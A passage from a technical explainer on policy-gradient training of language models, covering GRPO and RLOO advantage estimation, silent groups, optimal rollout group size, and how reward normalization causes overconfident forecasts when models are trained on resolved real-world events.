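### How noise changes during training

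The 840 and 400 episodes are noise-to-signal ratios, meaning the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the square of the true gradient. They apply only while the policy chooses A half the time. With the value as the baseline, the ratio in the running example rises to about 1,100 when the policy chooses A 90% of the time, and to about 10,200 at 99%. It is almost as high at 1%, when the policy almost always chooses the worse option and has the most room to improve.

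Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculate this ratio exactly for simple control systems where the policy adds random variation to a steering rule. The ratio typically rose as the policy approached the best one. As the random variation shrinks, the same small deviation changes the log-probability more, so the gradient estimates can grow without limit. When the policy fails to keep the system stable, the variance of the estimates also grows exponentially with episode length.

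In one experiment, a single noisy update near the optimum made the policy's variation very small. The ratio then rose sharply and performance collapsed. Larger batches delayed the collapse, and exact gradients prevented it. An accurate baseline can remove the growth in noise, but one whose error stays constant as the variation shrinks cannot. These calculations don't cover language models, which choose from a fixed list of tokens and so have gradients that behave differently. In the running example, for instance, the updates shrink as the policy becomes certain.

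Normalizing the advantages can undo that shrinkage. Qi and colleagues point out that when a model has nearly mastered its problems, almost all advantages are close to zero, and dividing them by their standard deviation amplifies the remaining noise. Removing normalization reduced overfitting in their small test and helped modestly on a larger set of problems. For A and B, luck keeps the standard deviation near 0.5 throughout training, so normalization would only double the step size.

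## Comparing only a few rollouts per prompt

Leave-one-out averaging and GRPO both compute the baseline from a group of rollouts, often eight or sixteen, for the same prompt. They need no critic and no record of earlier rewards, but their baseline averages only a few noisy rewards.

### One group of four

Suppose a policy samples four responses to a prompt, and only the first earns a reward of 1. The leave-one-out method, known as RLOO, gives each response this advantage:

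RLOO advantage = R_i − b_i, where b_i is the average of the other G − 1 rewards

With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the whole group, GRPO uses:

GRPO advantage = (R_i − μ) / σ

With k successes among G binary rewards, σ = √(k(G − k)) / G, which is 0.433 here.

| Reward | RLOO | Centered on the group mean | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 0 (three rollouts) | −0.33 each | −0.25 each | −0.58 each |

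The middle column leaves out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. Its entries are three-quarters of the RLOO entries. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the general identity:

R_i − μ = (G − 1)/G × (R_i − b_i)

The RLOO gradient is unbiased, so centering rewards on the group mean multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G without changing its direction. When G is 4, a learning rate 4/3 times as large compensates for this.

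The factor is harmless only if every prompt has the same group size. With two rollouts for one prompt and sixteen for another, the factors are 1/2 and 15/16, so centering, unlike RLOO, gives the first prompt about half the relative weight it should have.

### Groups that produce no update

A group is silent when all its rewards are equal. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, this happens with probability

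p^G + (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.1 and G = 8, that is 43%, almost all of it from groups with eight failures.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had attempted 64 times each. The silent share was 59% for groups of 4, 44% for groups of 8, 32% for groups of 16 and 17% for groups of 64. The model solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never. Bay and Yearick call these problems silent at any group size, which is too strong, because a problem with no successes in 64 attempts could still have a success rate of nearly 5%.

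When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, the group produces no update. Such groups don't bias the gradient, because the estimate is correct on average when their zeros are included. A baseline from outside the group would give them an update. For example, if Xu and Ding's record for a prompt predicted a 10% success rate, each of eight failures would get an advantage of −0.1.

### The bias in the groups that remain

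Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, examine only the groups that are not silent. In those groups, the average baseline is

(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

For p = 0.1 and G = 8, the mean of a group that is not silent averages about 0.176 instead of 0.1, because such a group has at least one success and therefore a mean of at least 0.125. Yang and colleagues prove that the baseline in these groups is too high on average when p is below one half, too low when p is above it, and right when p is exactly one half. They state that this bias is conditional on the group not being silent, and that the group mean is unbiased over all groups.

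They also prove that, in these groups, correct responses to hard prompts receive too small an advantage on average, and wrong responses to easy prompts too small a penalty. From this they argue that the policy learns too little from hard prompts and exploits easy ones too much. For centered advantages without the division, that does not follow. The averages for p = 0.1 and G = 8 show why:

| Response | True advantage | Average in groups that are not silent | Average over all groups |
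|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.900 | +0.788 | +0.788 |
| Wrong | −0.100 | −0.168 | −0.088 |

Both figures in the last column are 7/8 of the true advantage, which is the (G − 1)/G factor. A correct response on a hard prompt almost never lands in a silent group, so its shortfall comes from that factor alone. A wrong response gets no penalty in silent groups and too large a penalty in the others, and these two errors cancel, leaving the same factor.

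### Replacing silent groups

Discarding silent groups could still upset this balance, depending on how it changes the average update for each prompt. Among a prompt's successful responses, ∇log π averages ∇p/p. Its average over all responses is zero, so among failures it averages −∇p/(1 − p). Any rule that computes advantages from the group's rewards alone therefore moves the parameters, on average, along ∇p or directly against it. With binary rewards, the sensible rules differ only in how much weight they give each prompt. This holds whether success depends on the response alone or also on luck.

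DAPO, a widely used training recipe, includes a step called dynamic sampling, which replaces every silent group with a group for a new prompt drawn from the same collection. If a prompt's groups are silent with probability s, only a fraction 1 − s of them are kept on average, but the average update from the kept groups is 1/(1 − s) times as large. These two factors cancel, so each prompt has the same relative influence as before. Refilling the batch makes the whole gradient larger by one common factor, about 1.8 when 44% of groups are silent. It also takes about 1.8 times as many rollouts, so the procedure works like a larger batch with a higher learning rate.

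If training instead resamples the same prompt until its rewards differ, every prompt appears as often as before, but its average update is still 1/(1 − s) times as large. At G = 8, a prompt with a 1% success rate gets nearly 13 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. The prompt with the 1% success rate also needs about 13 groups, or 104 rollouts, to produce one usable group.

The table shows how much weight each rule gives a prompt, relative to a prompt that the policy solves half the time. Groups have eight rollouts except in the last row. The weights for success rates of 90% and 99% are the same as those for 10% and 1%, respectively.

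| Rule | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Centering, silent groups kept or replaced by new prompts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Centering, same prompt resampled until rewards differ | 1.7 | 12.8 |
| Centering with Yang and colleagues' remedy, threshold 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Dividing by the standard deviation | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Dividing by the standard deviation, very large groups | 1.7 | 5.0 |

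### Yang and colleagues' remedy

Their method, history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate C of the model's recent accuracy. It multiplies each advantage by

λ × e^(±|μ − C|)

where λ is a constant. On a prompt that looks harder than C, the sign is positive for correct responses and negative for wrong ones. On an easier prompt, the signs are reversed. If C is 0.5 and one response in eight is correct, the correct one's advantage grows by a factor of 1.45 and the others shrink to 0.69 of their size, before λ.

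Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO, DAPO and one other related method, and trained three models with each. Average accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points on five mathematics benchmarks and by 1.6 to 3.4 on two programming benchmarks. For example, adding HA-DW to GRPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics average from 46.5% to 48.7%. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the gain came from the hardest problems, where this model improved by 3.4 points.

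These consistent gains are good evidence that the weighting helps, but weaker evidence that a bias had held the models back. With C fixed at 0.5, HA-DW raises the weight of very easy and very hard prompts equally, and this version still improved the 4-billion-parameter model from 46.5% to 47.8%. The proof that HA-DW brings advantages closer to their true values also requires λ to lie in a range that depends on the group's success rate, and a single constant may not meet that requirement.

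### What dividing by the standard deviation optimizes

In a large group with binary rewards, σ approaches √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it turns the average update for a prompt into

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

GRPO then maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts instead of the average success rate. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), but Davis and Recht proved in 2025 that GRPO optimizes an arcsine transformation of the expected reward.

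The arcsine curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flattest in the middle, so raising a success rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%. If the policy can eventually solve every prompt, the same policy maximizes both objectives. The objectives can favor different policies when prompts compete for the same parameters or when luck keeps success rates below 100%. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time on each of two prompts, and another succeeds 100% of the time on one and 58% on the other. The first has the higher average, 80% against 79%, but the second has the higher arcsine total, 4.87 against 4.43, so GRPO would favor the second.

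Small groups weaken the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because prompts with extreme success rates often produce groups in which every rollout gets the same reward, and those groups contribute no gradient. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that in very large groups the division would raise the share of the gradient due to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

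In that simulation of 6,000 prompts, the quarter that started out hardest had a mean success rate after 150 steps of 0.99 with division by σ and 0.88 without it. Some of this difference may come from step size, since σ is never above 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update. Each prompt also had its own parameter, so improving the hard ones could not make the others worse.

The division therefore changes how much each prompt counts in training. This can help a trainer who wants the model to improve on hard prompts, but Bereket and Leskovec found that it also makes models overconfident in forecasting.

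### The best group size for a fixed budget

Larger groups give better baselines and fewer silent groups. But if the trainer can afford N rollouts per update, groups of G leave room for only N/G prompts. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyze this trade-off with the theory of U-statistics, which are averages over pairs or larger sets of observations. The RLOO gradient for one prompt is such an average. Each pair of rollouts contributes

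½ × (difference between their ∇log π) × (difference between their rewards)

Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, refined the analysis in November. With B prompts per update, the mean squared error of the gradient is

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1))

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, and c₂ is the noise that would remain with a perfect baseline. The last term is the extra noise from estimating the baseline with only G − 1 other rollouts. Substituting B = N/G gives

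(1/N) × (c₁G + c₂ + c₃/(G − 1))

The first term grows with G and the last one shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best size:

G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

Zhou and colleagues' March version gave G* as √(c₃/c₁) because it approximated G(G − 1) by G². In both versions, G* does not depend on the budget N. The formula already includes silent groups as estimates of zero, so a high proportion of silent groups isn't a separate reason to enlarge the groups.

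Gong and colleagues measured the ratios on five tasks after 150 training steps, using only the gradients of each model's last four layers. Their ratios give the following best sizes and, for other sizes, the increase in mean squared error at the same budget:

| Task | c₃/c₁ | Best G | Extra error, G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7.0 | 3.6 | 20% | 20% | 420% |
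| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6.3 | 47% | 1% | 134% |
| Prime factorization | 41 | 7.4 | 50% | 0.1% | 87% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 291 | 18 | 73% | 4% | 10% |
| DAPO-Math-17k (harder mathematics) | 507 | 24 | 78% | 6% | 4% |

Using eight rollouts per prompt comes within 20% of the minimum on every task. On the two established mathematics datasets, any number from 8 to 64 works nearly as well as the best one, so there is little to gain from searching for the exact optimum.

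Luck makes larger groups more useful because it keeps rewards noisy, which raises c₃, while small differences between actions keep c₁ low. Suppose the running example covers many kinds of patient, each with its own parameter and the same five-point gap between A and B. When the policy picks each treatment half the time, c₃ is about 0.0625 and c₁ is 0.0125², or about 0.00016. The ratio c₃/c₁ is then 400, and the best group size is about 21 rollouts. This calculation assumes that luck affects each rollout separately. If a single event decides the reward for the whole group, extra rollouts do not average out that event's luck.

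### Whether two rollouts are enough

Two is the smallest group that allows a comparison. With binary rewards, a pair with different rewards always has one success and one failure, so σ is always 0.5, and dividing by it only doubles every update. GRPO with two rollouts per prompt therefore maximizes the ordinary average success rate, without the arcsine distortion.

Two rollouts per prompt are therefore enough to get the right average direction, but they use the rollout budget less efficiently. Error falls in proportion to 1/N, so the percentages in the table also show how many more rollouts are needed to match the accuracy of the best group size. Pairs need 20% more for base conversion and 78% more for the harder mathematics. Pairs provide no training signal at least half the time, which means many updates come from a small part of the batch. They make most sense when prompts differ greatly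 and new ones are easy to obtain.

### What training experiments show

The formula predicts the accuracy of one gradient, and its predictions are only loosely related to test scores after training. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with 1,024 rollouts per update, split into groups of 4 to 128. Models trained with groups of 32 scored best at four of the five checkpoints, but with five runs per group size, most differences were not statistically significant.

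They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The best group size was 64 at budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 rollouts, and 128 at 4,096. This appears to contradict a rule that the best size doesn't depend on the budget. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the limited number of prompts caused the shift. Gong and colleagues' correction for drawing a batch of B prompts without repeats multiplies c₁ by about 1 − B/m, where m is the number of available prompts. For 64 prompts out of several thousand, this factor is about 0.99, too close to 1 to double the best size. Chance is a likelier explanation, because each result came from a single run and all six sizes scored between 76.7% and 77.6% at the largest budget.

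Gong and colleagues' results on a larger model are similarly uneven. They trained Qwen3-8B on the DAPO mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over ten benchmarks:

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 40.8% | 43.7% | 44.2% | 41.4% | 44.5% | 45.1% |

The theory doesn't explain why 32 would do worse than both 16 and 64. The dip suggests that separate runs can differ by about three points, more than the adaptive method's lead of 0.7 over the best fixed size. The evidence for that method is better on GSM8K and three synthetic tasks, where it generally had the highest accuracy averaged over five runs.

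The adaptive method estimates c₁ and c₃ from a separate pilot sample during training. Because c₁ is small, an unbiased estimate of it can be zero or negative, which would make the method use the largest group allowed. Gong and colleagues therefore add a multiple of the standard error to each estimate, which keeps the denominator away from zero. In 27 of 30 combinations of pilot sizes, this gave more accurate gradients than two simpler estimators. The pilots added 7% to 10% to the training time.

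All of these experiments gave the rollouts in a group the same prompt, but outside language models, grouped episodes may start differently. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure run, and grouped episodes that ran in parallel from random starting states. Groups of 8 generally beat larger ones, partly because smaller groups allowed more frequent updates, but the advantage largely persisted at equal numbers of updates.

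They suggest that larger groups mix unrelated episodes, so differences in return reflect the states visited more than the quality of the actions. Mixing does weaken the baseline, because the group mean can't remove differences between states, such as those between severe and mild cases at a clinic. But a random group of 8 is on average as mixed as a random group of 64, so mixing better explains why larger groups don't help than why they do worse. A learned critic, which can judge each state separately, beat all the methods without one on every task except pole balancing.

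A trainer can also vary the group size by prompt. In *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter model needed at least eight attempts to get its first correct answer on more than 28% of MATH problems. Their method assigns rollouts one at a time, moving the budget from prompts that already have both correct and incorrect answers to prompts that don't. They report that this improves training at the same total budget.

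Deciding in advance to give some prompts more rollouts than others may achieve little. If one prompt has a 50% success rate and another has 5%, eight rollouts each produce 1.33 groups with mixed rewards on average, and so do four for the first and twelve for the second. Assigning rollouts one at a time does better because sampling for a prompt can stop as soon as its results differ. But it also changes each prompt's weight, for the same reason that resampling does.

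### A procedure for choosing the group size

1. Check that the rollouts in a group start from the same situation and that chance affects each one separately. If they start differently, use a critic or a baseline for each situation instead of enlarging the group.
2. Before training, sample about 64 rollouts for each of a few hundred prompts. Estimate the success rates and calculate the share of silent groups at sizes 4, 8, 16 and 32.
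3. Fix the number of rollouts per update, including those in groups that will be discarded. Start with groups of 8, or 16 if the problems are hard or luck is large.
4. Use RLOO or plain centering if the goal is the average success rate. Divide by the standard deviation only if very easy and very hard prompts deserve extra weight.
5. Replace silent groups with new prompts. Resample the same prompt only if it should count for more.
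6. If pilot gradients are affordable, estimate c₁ and c₃ with an allowance for their uncertainty, and set G to 1 + √(c₃/c₁). Otherwise, compare half and double the starting size over several runs each, and switch only if the difference is larger than the spread between runs.
7. Repeat the estimate as the policy improves. Gong and colleagues found that the size chosen at the first step tended to be too large later, so they estimated it again after 25 steps, after 50, and every 50 steps from then on.

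## Training on events that happen only once: the case of forecasting

Comparing rollouts averages out luck only if chance affects each rollout separately. When a model forecasts a real event, every rollout in the group is scored against the same outcome. For example, eight rollouts may give different probabilities that a candidate will win an election, but nobody can rerun the election to score each one separately.

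Forecasting is the best-studied case of training on events that happen only once, mainly because a forecast rarely changes the event. Once the outcome is known, the trainer can calculate how any forecast would have scored, including ones the model never made. A clinic can't calculate how a patient would have responded to a treatment it didn't give. Researchers can also use past events instead of waiting for new ones, as long as the outcomes became known after the model's training data cutoff and the prompt contains only information from before the forecast date.

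### Scoring a probability

A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (f − y)², where f is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so trainers use its negative as the reward. The other common choice, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

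If the true probability is p, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right comes from chance, and no forecast can avoid it. The second is the cost of misjudging the probability.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.6. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.240, and a forecast of 0.99 has an expected score of 0.392, which is much worse. But when the event happens, the 0.99 forecast scores 0.0001 and the 0.6 forecast scores 0.16, so the overconfident forecast scores better on 60% of such questions. It is worse on average because it scores 0.98 on the other 40%, where the 0.6 forecast scores 0.36.

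A proper scoring rule rewards an honest probability, but it doesn't necessarily encourage a model to attempt hard questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) trained models on questions that require a name or a place, along with a probability that the answer is right. With a version of the Brier score as the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its responses. Adding one point for a correct answer cut this to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so an honest probability still earns the highest expected reward for any given answer.

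### Why more rollouts do not average out the world's luck

Once the outcome is fixed, the rollouts for a question are independent of one another, and averaging G of them divides their sampling noise by G. But the number they converge to still depends on the outcome:

variance of the gradient = variance from the outcome + (variance from sampling) / G

Suppose a policy chooses between forecasts of 0.6 and 0.99, each half the time, and one parameter raises the probability of choosing 0.99. The true gradient for that parameter is −0.038, which moves the policy away from overconfidence. But the average update is +0.040 if the event happens and −0.155 if it doesn't. This difference contributes 0.0091 to the variance of the update. With the expected reward as the baseline, sampling the forecast contributes another 0.0209 for a single rollout.

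| Questions | Rollouts per question | Variance of the gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0300 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.0117 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0091 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.0038 |

Eight questions with one rollout each give a better estimate than one question with a thousand rollouts. Unlimited rollouts on one question would show exactly which forecast scores better under the outcome that occurred, but 60% of the time that is the wrong forecast. A better baseline doesn't reduce this error either, because the baseline drops out of the average update for each outcome.

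With many rollouts per question, the noise in the gradient falls to the size of the signal after about

4p(1 − p) / (f − p)²

questions, if they have similar probabilities and independent outcomes. To favour 0.6 over 0.99, that is about 6 questions. To favour 0.6 over 0.65, it is 384, close to the 400 episodes for treatments A and B. Meeting the standard for a medical trial takes 7.85 times as many, or about 50 and 3,000. Outcomes can therefore correct gross overconfidence quickly, but they teach fine distinctions slowly.

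Smaller groups also work better when all the rollouts in a group share one outcome. When each rollout had its own luck, the best group size for A and B was about 21. In the forecasting example, the same formula gives a best size of two or three, and using groups of eight roughly doubles the error for a fixed number of rollouts. This assumes that the trainer can always find another question. If resolved questions are scarcer than computing power, extra rollouts on each question still remove some sampling noise.

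Repeating questions has the same limit, because it adds rollouts but no outcomes. Turtel and colleagues trained on each question only once, in chronological order, because they found that repeated passes led to severe overfitting. But Bereket and Leskovec made 16 passes over their laboratory data and still got well-calibrated forecasts for genes the model had not seen in training. Forecasts are well calibrated when events given a probability of, say, 70% happen about 70% of the time.

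### Why dividing by the standard deviation rewards overconfidence

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation only doubles every update when rewards come in pairs and each is 0 or 1. When scores can take many values, as in forecasting, the division discards the information that makes a proper scoring rule work.

Suppose half of a group forecasts 0.6 and the other half 0.99, and the true probability is 0.6.

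| Result | Chance | Reward for 0.6 | Reward for 0.99 | Advantage of 0.99, centered | Advantage of 0.99, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 60% | −0.16 | −0.0001 | +0.08 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 40% | −0.36 | −0.98 | −0.31 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.24 | −0.392 | −0.076 | +0.2 |

The overconfident forecast loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. The division removes this difference by turning every win into +1 and every loss into −1, so the forecast that wins more often gets the positive advantage.

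Bereket and Leskovec derive the general form for large groups. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and σ₀ the standard deviation if it doesn't. The division weights the two cases by p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀ instead of p and 1 − p. The policy therefore trains as if the odds of the event were

p/(1 − p) × σ₀/σ₁

The scoring rule determines the second factor when the group's forecasts lie close together. Let S₁(f) and S₀(f) be the rewards for a forecast f if the event does and doesn't happen. A proper score has its best expected value at f = p, where its slope must be zero:

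p S₁′(p) + (1 − p) S₀′(p) = 0

At any forecast m, the reward S₀ is therefore m/(1 − m) times as steep as S₁. The steeper reward spreads nearby forecasts further apart, so σ₀/σ₁ is about m/(1 − m) for a group centered on m. The effective odds are then

p/(1 − p) × m/(1 − m)

If the policy correctly forecasts 60%, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. Once the policy has moved to 69%, the odds are 1.5 × 2.25 = 3.375, a probability of 77%. Each further round multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the forecasts approach 100%. If the true probability is below 50%, the forecasts approach 0%.

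Bereket and Leskovec calculated the effect for the log and Brier scores and suspected that it holds for proper scores more generally. The argument from the slopes supports this, at least for smooth scores and forecasts close together. *ALPHABET* (2026) extends the formula to events with several possible outcomes. The division then weights each outcome by its probability divided by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs. Ye, Zhang and colleagues prove in the paper that this changes the best forecast unless all the spreads are equal. With several outcomes, the change can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

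### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had a hidden rate of "yes" answers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each question's answer was drawn once at its category's rate. The model was only a table that listed, for each category, the probability of choosing each forecast from 0.01 to 0.99. The reward was the log score. They measured calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between each bin's mean forecast and its share of "yes" answers.

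GRPO ended with an error of 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. GRPO had learned to forecast 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every other category. Rounding all probabilities this way would produce an error of about 0.24, so the measured error matches complete overconfidence.

In a second experiment, they trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly change a given pattern of activity in cells. Each question had one result from a real laboratory screen, and the model gave four forecasts per question. On genes held out from training, the calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The error was also low with RLOO (0.040) and PPO (0.038).

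A trainer who monitored only accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, would have missed the overconfidence in both experiments. All methods scored 75% on the artificial questions and 67% or 68% on the genes.

Turtel and colleagues found the same effect with questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without it, the share was 7.9%, but some responses mixed Chinese and English or became gibberish. The researchers penalized such text in later runs.

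Ye and colleagues provide the best evidence on real events, because they changed the division while keeping the model, questions and other settings the same. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched a news archive before each forecast. Many of the events had more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier score ran from 0 to 2. The untrained model scored 0.731.

| Training reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without division | Unusable forecasts, with and without division |
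|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 and 3 of 3,188 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 and 13 of 3,188 |

With the division, training on outcomes made the model worse than no training. About half of the gap in the first row comes from unusable responses, which received the worst possible score. In the second row, such responses hardly matter, so the gap comes almost entirely from worse probabilities. Accuracy again did not differ significantly.

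### Levy's coin flips and the collapse to 50%

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), a University of Oxford thesis, is more pessimistic about training on outcomes. Levy took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. A problem whose answer was 60 was labeled 100 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise. The training thus imitated forecasting, but with known probabilities.

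Levy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 512 problems in three ways and measured how often it gave the original answer:

- With the true answers as labels, it was right 75% of the time.
- With rewards only for the correct format, it was right about 67.5% of the time.
- With coin flips as labels, it was right about 65% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs.

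Levy concluded that learning from the coin flips usually did harm, but the evidence for this is weak because the gap between coin flips and format rewards is only one standard deviation. It is clearer that learning from the coin flips failed to bring improvement. The 512 outcomes were also too few for fine distinctions, since by the earlier calculation it takes about 3,000 to tell 60% from 65% reliably.

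In another experiment, Levy trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. The models could read Wikipedia as it stood on the forecast date. They all ended up forecasting 50% for every question, which earns a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcome. Levy attributed this to the noise in the outcomes.

Levy's training divided the reward by its standard deviation. In a note added on 25 October 2026, Levy regrets this choice in light of Bereket and Leskovec's results and writes that it weakens the thesis's outcome-based results. The division also made the comparison uneven, because it put only the coin-flip training at a disadvantage. When the label is a true probability, the reward for a question has only one possible form, so the division changes the size of the update but not the best forecast, but when the label is a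 coin flip, it pulls the best forecast towards 0 or 100.

The division explains the collapse to 50% less convincingly, since it should push forecasts towards the extremes. One possibility is that the models found too little useful information and moved towards a safe forecast. Once all the rollouts in a group forecast 50%, they receive the same reward, so the group gives no training signal and the policy stays at 50%.

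### Models that learned from resolved events

Several other groups have trained successful forecasters on outcomes. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model that read news headlines on 10,000 Polymarket questions. On 1,265 later questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.215, and a version trained with a separate baseline and no division scored 0.199. Training on about 100,000 more program-generated questions and combining seven forecasts per question brought the score to 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's larger o1. Because this last step changed both the training data and the number of forecasts, it is unclear how much of the further gain came from the additional questions.

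More recently, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on only 5,120 yes-or-no questions, which a program generated from news. A separate language model read later articles to determine each outcome. Qwen3-32B made four forecasts per question, and each forecast's reward was its log score minus the average of the four, without dividing by their standard deviation. On 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered the score only to 0.239.

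Much of this gain probably came from better calibration, as the calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. If the gap between forecast and observed frequency was the same in every bin, miscalibration added 0.047 to the untrained model's Brier score and 0.011 to the trained model's. The difference is about half of the total gain. A fault that affects all forecasts is also the easiest to correct by training on outcomes, because every question provides evidence about it.

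Ye and colleagues used even fewer events, 1,028, and sampled 16 rollouts for each forecast. Their best model, trained without the division, lowered the Brier score on later events from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. They then gave fixed sets of articles to different models. With the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Using articles found by the trained model instead of the untrained one improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Training thus helped mostly by improving how the model turned evidence into probabilities, and less by helping it find better evidence.

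Their best model had also forecast each training event on several dates, for a total of 3,965 combinations of event and date. Training on one date per event gave a Brier score of 0.668. The extra dates added no new outcomes, so they could not average out luck as new events would, but they exposed the model to more varied evidence. For the same number of rollouts, the single-date version also repeated each combination about four times as often, which may have encouraged overfitting.

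Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) report a less clear success in *Do Your Own Research*. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions, with eight rollouts per question and the Brier score as the reward. The model ran its own web searches, and filters removed pages with information from after the forecast date. On 265 later questions, its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it submitted a forecast almost every time instead of 79% of the time. With only about 26 questions per bin, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of about 0.07 by chance.

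Afifi and colleagues emphasize that their model's Brier score of 0.254 was better than the 0.256 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That difference is far too small to rank two forecasters on 265 questions. Although training improved the model's calibration, both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would earn. The questions were hard, since the researchers had excluded those on which the market was nearly certain, but the market scored 0.189.

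### Which explanations the evidence supports

| Training | Model parameters | Training questions | Labels | Division | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, coin flips | 1.5 billion | 512 | Simulated outcomes | Yes | 65% correct, against 67.5% with format rewards |
| Levy, market prices | 1.5 billion | 512 | Prices | Yes | Cross-entropy with prices fell from 1.66 to 0.42 |
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion | 10,000, then about 100,000 more | Outcomes | No | Brier score fell from 0.215 to 0.190 |
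| *Future-as-Label* | 32 billion | 5,120 | Outcomes judged by a language model | No | Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 |
| Ye and colleagues | 106 billion | 1,028 events, 3,965 forecast dates | Outcomes | No | Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 (scale of 0 to 2) |
| Afifi and colleagues | 35 billion | 2,113 | Outcomes | Described only as GRPO | Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128 |
| Chandak and colleagues | 8 billion | About 52,000, plus 2,000 from Metaculus | Outcomes taken from news articles | No | Accuracy and calibration improved |

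The evidence against the division is the strongest, because three groups compared training with and without it, using models of very different sizes. In all three cases the division made forecasts more extreme, as the mathematics predicts.

In these results, models learned from outcomes despite the noise. About 1,000 events were enough for a clear improvement in one case and about 5,000 in another. But these models were much larger than the one in the coin-flip experiment, and they may have needed only to correct how they stated probabilities. Repeating the coin flips without the division, and with several thousand problems, would show how much the division and the number of problems each contributed to Levy's result.

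Training on more questions helps when the rest of the training stays the same. Chandak and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on subsets of their news questions, and both accuracy and Brier score kept improving as the subsets grew. They also argue that yes-or-no questions give noisier rewards than questions with free-text answers, because poor reasoning often reaches the right yes or no by chance but rarely produces the right name. But training only on free-text questions did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

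The quality of the questions can matter more than their number. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made Qwen3-8B worse, perhaps because many of them contained hints about the answer. Removing the hints made training useful, but 10,000 questions that had passed every filter gave better results than 30,000 that had passed only the filter for hints. Comparing experiments by their number of questions is therefore not very informative.

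### What market prices add and what errors they import

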